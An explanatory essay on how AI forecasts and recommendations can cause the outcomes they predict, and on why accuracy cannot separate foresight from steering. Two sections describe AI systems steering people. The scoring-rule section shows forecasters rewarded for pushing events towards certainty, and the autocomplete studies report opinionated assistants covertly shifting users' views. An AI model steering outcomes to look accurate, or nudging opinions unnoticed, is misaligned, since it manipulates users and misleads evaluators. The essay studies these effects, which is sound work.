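# Measuring whether an AI system caused the outcome it predicted or recommended

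## A correct forecast and a caused outcome look the same

AI systems forecast which borrowers will default, which patients will return to hospital and which pupils will leave school early, and many also recommend what to do. People act on these outputs, and their actions can change the predicted events. When a forecast comes true, the system may have detected something that was going to happen anyway, or the forecast may have helped to make it happen. Telling the two apart is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Sociologists have written about this problem since the 1940s. Machine-learning researchers took it up more recently under the name performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts.

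In a hypothetical case, a school uses an AI system to flag pupils who are likely to fail their final exams. In September, the system flags 100 pupils. After reading the list, some teachers arrange extra lessons and others lower their expectations. In June, 60 of the 100 fail.

Nobody knows how many of the same 100 pupils would have failed if the school had never seen the list, so we can't tell whether the flags did any good.

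| Failures with the flags (observed) | Failures without the flags (never observed) | Difference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | none | Foresight only |
| 60 | 45 | 15 more | The flags did harm |
| 60 | 75 | 15 fewer | The flags helped |

The school's files contain the same names, marks and 60% hit rate in all three rows. If nobody had acted on the list, 45% of the flagged pupils would have failed in the harmful case and 75% in the helpful one. The hit rate is therefore a misleading measure of whether the system helped, because acting on the flags raised it in the harmful case and lowered it in the helpful one.

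### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the missing number with potential outcomes. Each pupil has two of them: the result with the flag, Y₁, and the result without it, Y₀, where 1 stands for failing and 0 for passing. Let D equal 1 if the school receives the flag and 0 if it does not. The result that ends up in the files is then

Y = Y₁D + Y₀(1 − D).

Zezulka and Genin use this equation in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* for decisions that follow a prediction, and it also applies to the flags themselves. For a flagged pupil, D is 1, so the second term vanishes and the files contain Y₁. The other value, Y₀, is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same pupil if nobody had used the system or if its output had been different.

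Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the impossibility of observing both values the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth grader can spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, and nobody will ever see the score the same child would have earned on the other. Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "The effect of the flags" could mean the flags compared with no list at all, or compared with the list that experienced teachers would have drawn up, and the two effects may differ widely.

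### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if using it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if using it makes that outcome less likely. On balance, the flags were self-fulfilling in the second row of the table and self-defeating in the third, as a school hopes a warning will be.

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, coined the term and illustrated it with a solvent bank that collapses because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He mentioned the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The usual example of a suicidal prophecy is a wheat forecast from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Buck, quoted in Harel (2026), *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An economist predicts a glut and a fall in prices, growers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, and the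 glut never happens.

Merton had in mind a false belief that becomes true. That doesn't cover the flagged pupils who would have failed anyway but whose failure came about through the flag. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021), a paper on prognosis for coma patients, distinguishes two kinds of self-fulfilment. It is *transformative* if the outcome would otherwise have been different, and *operative* if the prediction determined only how the same outcome came about. Suppose the school moves a flagged pupil to a slower class, where she loses interest and fails. The flag was transformative if she would have passed in her old class, and operative if she would have failed there too because she didn't revise.

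*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* adds a related case, the self-securing prophecy, in which a prediction makes an outcome certain without helping to cause it. Among the flagged pupils, an example would be a teacher who expects failure and is ready to mark down a borderline paper, but receives one so weak that any marker would fail it.

In an operative case, Y₁ and Y₀ are equal, so comparing failure counts will not detect it, however large the sample. Tracing who read the flag and what they did next can show that the flag influenced what happened, but often not whether the pupil would have failed anyway.

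### Forecasts, recommendations and the people who respond

The school's flag is a forecast of what will happen, and the June results show whether it was true. A recommendation, such as moving a pupil to an easier course, is about what somebody should do, and no event makes it true or false. But it implies that the pupil will do better on the easier course than off it, and the school only ever sees one of those two outcomes.

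In practice, the line between forecasting and recommending is blurred. Zezulka and Genin point out that "high risk" can mean high risk whatever you do, or high risk unless you intervene. A teacher may give up on a flagged pupil under the first reading or arrange tuition under the second, so the same flag can push two similar pupils in opposite directions. The model usually estimates the risk if the school proceeds as usual, including whatever help such pupils have tended to get, so its estimate supports neither reading. Zezulka and Genin would have developers report estimates of the risk with help and the risk without it. That removes the ambiguity, though these estimates rest on assumptions and are hard to make for any kind of help that nobody has yet tried. Other systems output a decision instead of a forecast, such as a list of the hundred people who should get a training place.

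A prediction or recommendation affects the outcome only when someone responds to it. That person may be the subject of the forecast. Merton mentions a student so convinced of failing that he worries instead of studying. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports experimental evidence that telling people their algorithmic scores could shift their behaviour towards those scores, even when the scores were fundamentally wrong. The person who responds may also be a teacher. In Rosenthal and Jacobson's Oak School experiment, published in 1968, researchers told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to make remarkable gains, but they had actually picked the children at random, about a fifth of the school. Eight months later, those children had gained more in IQ than their classmates. A response can also change only the measurement. For example, a teacher who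 marks flagged pupils more severely raises the number of failures without changing what any pupil knows.

Philosophers disagree about how much thought a response to a prediction must involve. Harel counts only the reactions of agents who have come to believe the prediction. Others ask only whether making the prediction public helped cause it to come true or false. The wider test is more useful for measuring causation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a poor score, which adds to the applicant's burden and can cause the default. Software could set that rate without anyone at the bank believing anything about the applicant, and the loan would still be just as hard to repay.

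### Apparent vindication

An apparent vindication is an outcome that people take as proof that a system was right because it matches the system's forecast or recommendation. Merton wrote that the prophet will cite "the actual course of events as proof that he was ...". Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misreading part of the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his account, at least some of the people involved do not realize that they helped cause the result, and they assume that the belief was true from the outset because events bore it out.

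In the simplest case, a forecast comes true because it helped cause the outcome. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen describe a defendant whom a risk tool classes as likely to reoffend. He goes to prison and later reoffends, as the tool predicted, but mainly because of what prison did to him.

People credit a recommendation when those who follow it do well. Suppose 80% of the pupils who adopt an AI study plan pass, compared with 60% of those who ignore it. Keen pupils are more likely to adopt a study plan and more likely to pass without one, so keenness alone might explain the 20-point difference. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient's wish for a treatment may be related to their general health, and so to their prospects, even if they never receive it.

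A user's satisfaction with the advice is even weaker evidence. Suppose a pupil drops physics for geography at a chatbot's suggestion, enjoys geography and rates the chatbot highly. She is comparing geography with a year of physics that she has to imagine. The advice may also have changed what she cares about, and therefore how she judges the advice.

### Three questions about cause

Disputes over whether a system "caused" something often run together three separate questions.

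A system influences outcomes if Y₁ differs from Y₀ for even one pupil, so one dependable contrast is enough to show influence. The Oak School experiment has the right design for this. Its names were chosen at random, so the list contained no foresight, and any gap beyond chance had to come from how people responded to it. A single school can't show how large such effects usually are, though. Showing that a system has no influence is much harder. In the first row of the table, 60 pupils fail with or without the flags. That could be pure foresight, but the total would also be 60 if the flags discouraged ten pupils who would have passed and rescued ten who would have failed. Each of those groups could be as large as 40.

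**How large is the average effect?** Holland gets around the fundamental problem by estimating the average of Y₁ − Y₀ over a population instead of its value for one person. This means measuring the average outcome with the system in one group and without it in another. The two groups have to be alike in other respects, and random assignment is the most reliable way to arrange that.

An evaluation also has to specify what "the system" includes. The World Bank's *Guatemala* (2025) describes a trial in 4,000 schools with four arms. The first received nothing, the second received training and a manual on keeping pupils in school, the third received these and a list of the sixth-graders at high risk of dropping out, and the fourth received all of this plus small behavioural nudges. The list's effect is the difference in outcomes between the second and third arms. Anyone who compared the third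 arm with the first would wrongly attribute the effect of the training and manual to the list.

We can't infer the size of a system's effect from its accuracy. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a real case like the invented school, a statewide early warning system that Wisconsin launched in 2012. Nearly 97% of the pupils it rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those it rated high-risk, so the scores sort pupils well. To estimate the ratings' effect, the researchers used the cut-off scores at which a pupil's risk category changes. They estimated that being placed in a higher-risk category raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. So nearly a decade of records on more than 200,000 pupils is compatible with a useful effect, no effect or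 slight harm.

**Did the system cause this particular outcome?** Suppose the school flagged a pupil named Leila, and she failed. Her parents want to know whether the flag was the reason. Dawid and Musio call this a question about the "causes of effects" and treat it as a different kind of problem from estimating the effects of causes. They introduce it through a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had caused theirs. Even when it is known that a woman took the drug and developed diabetes, it remains uncertain whether she would have developed it without the drug. The court found for Pfizer. It left open whether the highest dose could cause diabetes, but held that the plaintiffs could not establish causation in the two individual cases chosen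 for closer attention.

Knowing the average effect would not settle Leila's case either. In the second row of the table, the flags raised the number of failures from 45 to 60. They may have harmed 15 pupils and helped nobody, in which case they caused 15 of the 60 failures. They could also have harmed 55 pupils and rescued 40, which would give the same totals but mean that they caused 55 of the 60. If nothing distinguishes Leila from the others who failed, the probability that she failed because of the flag is anywhere between 25% and about 92%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that such a range remains even with the best possible data on average effects. A larger study would estimate the 45 and the 60 more precisely but leave the range about as wide. Narrowing it requires a different kind of information, such as what Leila's teachers did after seeing her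 name on the list.

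## Why accuracy cannot separate foresight from steering

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so change the outcome it predicted. He thought this problem set forecasts about society apart from forecasts about nature. Publishing a forecast of an eclipse, for example, does not affect the eclipse. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning work on the subject, begins with Morgenstern's argument.

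A paper published in 1954 showed that a forecast can change the outcome and still be exactly right. The paper was a reply to the claim that influence always spoils a forecast. If that claim were true, accuracy would be quite a good test of foresight, because only a forecaster whom everyone ignored could have an excellent record.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts in a paper published the same year. All three asked when a public prediction could still come true and found that one condition is enough.

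Let p be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows if p is published. The forecast comes exactly true when p = R(p), and a value of p with this property is a fixed point. Suppose that R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Now look at the gap

g(p) = R(p) − p.

The gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, because R(p) always lies between 0 and 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem, and R(p) = p at that point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

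Take an invented election. Without any published forecast, a candidate would get 48% of the vote. Some voters like to back a winner, so publishing p changes the result to

R(p) = 0.48 + 0.5(p − 0.50).

A pollster privately expects a candidate to get 48% of the vote if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 50% wouldn't change the result, but each point below 50% lowers the candidate's share by half a point. The candidate therefore gets 47% if the pollster publishes 48%, and 46.5% if the pollster publishes 47%. The forecast is correct when p = R(p), where p is the published forecast and R(p) is the resulting share. This gives p = 0.46, so if the pollster publishes 46%, the candidate gets 46%.

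That forecast has no error, yet publishing it lowered the candidate's share from 48% to 46% and doubled the margin of defeat from four points to eight. Now suppose another pollster forecasts 46% for a candidate who would have got 46% with or without polls. The two pollsters have identical records, and no measure of error can distinguish them, because every such measure compares the forecast p with the result R(p). The effect of publishing the first forecast is R(p) minus 48%, but nobody could observe the 48% once the forecast was published.

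If voters instead sympathized with the underdog, the plus sign before 0.5 would become a minus. The accurate forecast would then be about 48.7%, and publishing it would raise the candidate's share by two-thirds of a point. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong either effect is, so the half-point is only for illustration.

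The 1954 result guarantees that an accurate public forecast exists, but the pollster still has to find it, which in this example means knowing R. The guarantee also depends on continuity, which can fail. If complacent supporters stay at home once the forecast reaches 50%, the candidate might get 52% after any forecast below 50% and 48% after any other, and no published forecast would be accurate. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

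Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids both difficulties by letting the forecaster randomize. In the example with the complacent supporters, a pollster could toss a coin to choose between forecasting 50% and a figure just below it. Over many such elections, the forecasts and the results would both average about 50%. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn rules of this kind from experience, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n forecasts. The proof requires outcomes to stay within a fixed range, but it doesn't require continuity. It shows that forecasts match outcomes on average, across a chosen set of tests, not that any single forecast will come true. For a system that issues thousands of forecasts, though, people usually call a match on average a good record, and the system can achieve one even when its forecasts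 strongly influence the outcomes.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

The election had one fixed point. A curved response can have several, and then the forecaster's choice among accurate forecasts is also a choice among outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

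R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. If the risk would have been 20% with no forecast printed, a forecast of 10% halves it and a forecast of 90% more than quadruples it. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast. The 60% forecast is also correct, but it is unstable. If the newspaper keeps adjusting its forecasts to the observed frequency of runs, they will fall towards 10% if they start slightly below 60% and rise towards 90% if they start slightly above.

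A common measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for a run and 0 for no run. Lower is better. At a fixed point a run happens with probability p, so the expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Even the best forecast's expected error is largest when an event has a 50% chance of happening, as with a coin toss, and falls towards zero as the chance approaches 0% or 100%. A forecaster who can influence events therefore scores best by making their outcomes nearly certain.

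| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. If the lower fixed point had been at 20%, its score would have been 0.16, and the 90% forecast would have counted as more accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, the best-scoring fixed point is either the highest or the lowest under any proper scoring rule (one that gives honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts have no influence).

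The newspaper that announces a run as certain gets the best score in the table, even though its forecast isn't a fixed point. The forecast overstates the risk by more than five points, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the gain in score outweighs the error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast usually differs from the true probability, which matters for anyone who rewards forecasters for accuracy.

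### Two ways for a model to have a low error

Machine-learning systems rarely publish one number for everyone. They produce a separate forecast for each person, from a model whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable parameters, written θ. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, extended the earlier economic argument to such models. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution and the developer looks for the model with the lowest average error, or risk, on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the data that result from putting model θ into use. The *performative risk* of the model is its average error on the data that it helps to produce:

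PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A *stable* model has the lowest risk of all models on the data that its own use produces. An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model's use produces. If predictions have no influence, these are the same model.

The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a video platform. Half of the platform's users are cyclists. When a cycling video appears in a neutral position, 70% of the cyclists and 30% of the other users watch it. The platform shows the video more prominently to users with a higher forecast chance of watching. Prominence adds two percentage points to a user's chance of watching for every ten points the forecast is above 50%, and subtracts two for every ten points below.

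Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts. Pick a reference model φ, and then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the learning term, the error θ would have on the data under φ. The part in brackets is the steering term, the change in error caused by θ's effect on the data. For the video platform, let φ be a model that forecasts 50% for everybody, so every user sees the video in a neutral position. The learning term then measures how well a model fits what people would do on their own. The table gives the forecasts for cyclists (those for other users mirror them) and uses squared error, as in the Brier score.

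| Model | Forecast | Cyclists who watch | Learning term | Steering term | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to viewing in a neutral position | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | −0.016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.2125 | −0.025 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.228 | −0.044 | 0.183 |

From top to bottom, the total error falls while the learning term rises. Anyone who ranks the three models by error in use will pick the one whose forecasts are furthest from what users would have done without it. The platform's own records contain only the last column, and the platform would need data from a period of neutral placement to split that total into its two terms. In practice, the reference is usually an older model, so even the learning term describes people whom that model has already influenced.

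Steering doesn't require intent. The stable model has a negative steering term simply because prominent videos get more views. The term can also be positive, as when a traffic app's warning of a jam sends drivers elsewhere or a school's flags lead to successful help. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such cases. They use "steering" differently, to mean moving people towards good outcomes whether or not the forecasts come true. A school that wants this would choose a measure that counts failures and ignores forecast errors.

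### Why data from a stable point cannot refute the model

Suppose the platform has settled on the stable model and an analyst uses the logs to evaluate it. The model forecast 75% for cyclists, and 75% of them watched. The analyst then tests rival models on the same logs, including one that forecasts 70%, the true figure for cyclists who see the video in a neutral position. That model's error is 0.190, against 0.1875 for the model in use, so the analyst rejects it. Retraining on these logs would produce the same model the platform already has.

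The analyst has made no statistical mistake, but more data of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. All the logs come from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the stable model, so they include nobody who saw the video under a rival model's forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers "an apt metaphor" for stable points, because the data give no reason to change the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can check stability with data from a single model, but checking optimality requires the data that every other model would have produced. For the same reason, the logs can't show what would have happened without any system.

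Perdomo shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still pass more searching tests, such as checking its forecasts separately for every age group, district and level of risk. An observer would then think that it had no influence. The predictor can do this while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose that each event happens with exactly the probability forecast, so that R(p) = p. A system that gives everybody a 50% chance is then perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in that world. A system that gives everybody a 100% chance has no error. Neither system's record would show what people would have done without the forecast.

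### When a successful trial does not carry over

Developers often test a system on a limited group before releasing it more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) asked what accuracy in such a sample guarantees about the wider population when both may react to the predictions. They assume a limit on how strongly people react, but nothing about the direction, and derive an upper bound on how much larger the error can be in the population than in the sample.

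In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the rest of the population negates them. One example is a routing app tested in San Francisco and then released across the Bay Area. The test drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, which lowers its error as much as any response could. After the release, the other drivers do the opposite of what it predicts, which raises its error as much as any response could. The company could not foresee this from the app's accuracy in the trial. This worst case limits what anyone can guarantee. Real populations will seldom be so contrary, but enthusiastic volunteers in a trial may well respond differently from the general public.

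The guarantee also weakens as more of the sample reacts, which Rodemann and colleagues describe as a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. They illustrate this with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them, about 3%, had changed. Because records of real forecasts are rarely available, the researchers treated those changes as responses to a model that assigns job training. At 95% confidence, the model's error on the original population could exceed its error on the sample by up to 0.30, on a logarithmic scale where a forecast of 50% for everyone scores about 0.69. Ordinary sampling error accounted for about 0.01 of that margin, and the 3% whose records changed accounted for the other 0.29. The bound is loose because it has to cover every possible pattern of response, but a larger sample would barely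 reduce it if the same share of people reacted.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend relying on the model fitted before anyone had reacted. The later data remain useful for estimating how many people respond.

### What accuracy does show

A calibrated forecast is informative about the world in which people use it, even if the forecast affects the outcome. If 75% of cyclists watch the video whenever the platform forecasts 75%, the platform can use that figure to plan server capacity. A depositor who reads a correct forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run has good reason to worry, whatever caused the risk. The forecasts' accuracy is insufficient only for determining what would have happened under a different forecast or none. If nobody saw or acted on the forecasts before the outcomes were known, they were private predictions in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, and their accuracy can't be the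 result of steering.

When forecasts have only a weak influence on outcomes, the stable and optimal models give similar forecasts. Suppose that on the video platform, raising the forecast by ten points raised viewing by only 0.2 points instead of two. The stable model would forecast 70.4% for cyclists and the optimal one 70.8%, both close to the true 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that stable and optimal models lie near each other if the error measure is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound for yes-or-no forecasts under the Brier score. If moving the forecast by one point moves the true probability by at most L points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L/2. With L at 0.02, that is one percentage point.

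These results compare one forecast with another, so they can miss the effect of publishing any forecast at all. Suppose that any published rating of a bank, good or bad, makes depositors nervous and raises the risk of a run from 20% to 40%. Then L is zero and a forecast of 40% is exactly right, but half of the risk comes from publication. *Performative power*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define through potential outcomes, can include the comparison between publishing and not publishing. It is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by choosing a different action from a given list, which can include switching the system off. Under certain regularity conditions, performative power limits how much a firm can reduce its error by steering, so a firm with none can reduce its error only by learning. A small forecasting service with many competitors may be close to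 that position, but a dominant traffic app probably isn't.

How weak an effect must be before it can be ignored depends on the use. If the bandwagon effect in the election were 0.05 points per point instead of 0.5, the accurate forecast would be 47.9%, and publishing it would lower the candidate's vote share by about a tenth of a point. A pollster could ignore that, but a platform that makes a billion recommendations a day might not want to ignore an effect of the same size.

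Accuracy becomes informative again only after a separate measurement of how strongly the predictions influence outcomes. In Wisconsin's early warning system, the graduation rates of low-risk and high-risk pupils differed by about 27 percentage points. If pupils near the cut-off scores are typical, the ratings would account for only about two of those points, even at the harmful end of the estimated range. Most of the gap must therefore reflect differences between the pupils that existed before anyone acted on their scores.

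## How successful influence removes the evidence of itself

To measure how strongly a system influences outcomes, an evaluator needs evidence of what happens without it. This evidence is usually plentiful on the day an organisation switches the system on, because existing records predate the system, most people haven't yet seen its output, and users can still say what they think unaided. Using the system can then destroy this evidence in five ways, and the loss is often greatest where the system's influence is strongest.

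### Nobody investigates a forecast that comes true

The school in the earlier example could have run its system for a year before showing teachers any flags, and counted the correct flags and the false alarms. Once teachers act on the flags, helpful influence lowers the hit rate and harmful influence raises it.

In the harmful case, at least 15 of the 60 pupils who failed would otherwise have passed. Their flags would then have been false alarms, which the school needs as evidence that a flag can be wrong. Because the harm made these pupils fail, their flags looked correct. In coma care, a forecast of death can hide its own error in the same way if it leads doctors to withdraw life support from a patient who would have survived.

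In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published hospital model and altered the patient records as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its measured accuracy fell substantially. In a second simulation, a prediction system raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, which was enough to distort the measured share of correct alerts by about 65% of its true value. The researchers warn that hospitals could update or abandon good models because of these distortions.

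*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) notes that guidance from American and European medical regulators focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that monitored only performance would investigate a helpful system and leave a harmful one alone.

If staff respond only to alerts, the system doesn't change whether patients without an alert deteriorate. The hospital can therefore still find the cases the system missed, but it can no longer tell which alerts were right.

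### Nobody is left to compare with

Before a launch, everybody is a possible comparison. A gradual launch keeps some people unexposed for a while, and a universal one leaves nobody.

Scotland's SPARRA system estimates a resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The health service has used it since 2006, and its third version has produced monthly scores for almost the whole population since 2012–13. Family doctors can look up the scores and intervene. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the fourth version from the 2013–2018 records of about 4.8 million people. Version 3 was in use throughout that period.

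Residents without a score make a poor comparison group because most either had no contact with the health service or fell outside the groups that version 3 covers. Of the records that the researchers excluded, mainly for lack of a score, 3.4% were followed by an emergency admission or death within a year, compared with 8.9% of those they kept. Anyone who compared the two groups directly might conclude that SPARRA causes hospital admissions.

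A system can also affect people who never receive its output. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) points out that doctors may learn how a risk score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without one. This interference makes the difference between patients with and without scores smaller than the system's full effect. People who rely on a system may also refuse to join a trial that takes it away.

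### Retraining turns the influence into the new baseline

Models go out of date as populations and working practices change, so developers refit them to recent data. Data from before the first launch describe the risk without the system, but later data also include the effects of what people did in response to the previous version.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose that a hospital has many such patients and that doctors treat each one with a probability equal to the score, s. The share who fall ill is then

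r = 0.10s + 0.50(1 − s) = 0.50 − 0.40s.

At each refit, the developers set the new score equal to the latest illness rate.

| Version of the score | Score | Patients treated | Patients who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0% | 50% |
| First | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| Third | 38% | 38% | 34.8% |
| Fourth | 34.8% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| After many refits | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

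The scores settle where s = 0.50 − 0.40s, which gives s = 0.50/1.40, or about 35.7%. The score is now exactly right for patients as the hospital currently treats them, but the current scores and illness rates don't show the original 50% risk. They would be the same if the patients' risk had always been 35.7% and treatment had no effect.

The patients are also worse off. Under the first version, doctors treated half of them and 30% fell ill. The later score understates the danger, so doctors treat fewer patients and nearly six more in every hundred fall ill. Where the score settles depends on how strongly doctors respond to it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention a stable score of 30%, which would require doctors to treat half of the patients who receive that score.

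In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed this process in general. They assumed that a higher score prompts a stronger intervention, that interventions lower the risk, and that each refit estimates the current risk perfectly but ignores older data. Under these assumptions, exactly one score is a fixed point, meaning that a refit leaves it unchanged. Whether repeated refits reach it depends on how far the observed risk falls for each point added to the score. In the example, the risk falls by 0.4 points, so each new score is two-fifths as far from the fixed point of 35.7% as the one before, on the opposite side. If the fall is less than one point at every score, the scores always settle at the fixed point. If it is one point or more at the fixed point, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they started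 at the fixed point.

An extreme case shows why the scores alternate. Suppose that doctors treat everybody who scores above 40% and nobody below. If everybody scores 50%, doctors treat them all and 10% fall ill. The next score is therefore 10%, so doctors treat nobody and the illness rate returns to 50%. (The theorem assumes a smooth response, but a steep enough curve has the same effect.) The alternation harms patients in every second period, but it preserves the evidence because the untreated risk keeps reappearing. When the scores settle instead, nothing draws attention to the problem.

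The 2021 paper also proves that a better method of fitting models can appear to perform worse once interventions have changed the data. Managers may then reject an improved model because the earlier one led to effective interventions.

In Scotland, version 4 of SPARRA could underestimate risks that doctors were already acting on because of version 3. If high scores led doctors to follow patients with some risk factor more closely, that factor would look less dangerous in the new training data. The developers suggested showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy. This guards against underestimates but doesn't recover what the risk would have been without SPARRA. Version 3 may not capture that risk either, because doctors had been using earlier versions since 2006. The developers present this influence on the data as a potential hazard, and its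 size in Scotland is unknown.

### People take the new view as their own

People can say what they think before they use a system. If they are asked afterwards whether it changed their opinion, they can report a change only if they noticed one.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a writing assistant can change people's opinions. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, as a control group. The others received suggestions as they typed from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against social media. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about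 twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small effects.

Few participants noticed. When the assistant shared their opinion, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced and 34% thought it had influenced their argument. When it disagreed with them, the figures were 30% and 20%. The average shift was so small that many participants may not have changed their minds at all, and they would have been right to deny any influence.

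The researchers asked participants only at the end what they had believed before the task, because people who have already stated a position tend to stick to it. The assistants shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If people misremember their old opinion as closer to their new one, asking them how far they have moved will underestimate the change.

A larger study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, dealt with this by measuring some opinions in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardized tests in schools, some of them with an assistant that favoured testing. The assisted writers' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's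 on a five-point scale than the control group's did. Opinions also shifted among the 30% or so of assisted writers who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. Assisted writers moved from those positions towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't move. Most people who saw the biased suggestions still called the assistant reasonable and balanced. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference to the shift.

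Both studies show what deliberately one-sided assistants can do, but they didn't test ordinary autocomplete. They also measured opinions soon after the writing task, and nobody knows whether these shifts last, although some effects of social-media feeds have outlasted the feeds.

### Approval comes from preferences that may have changed

Many companies judge their systems by user satisfaction, but a system can change the preferences behind the rating, as it may have done for the pupil who dropped physics for geography. Suppose that before the advice she would have rated a year of physics at 7 out of 10 and a year of geography at 5, but a year later her interests have changed and she would rate physics at 5 and geography at 8. The advice left her two points worse off by her old preferences and three points better off by her new ones, but a satisfaction survey records only her new rating of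 8 for geography.

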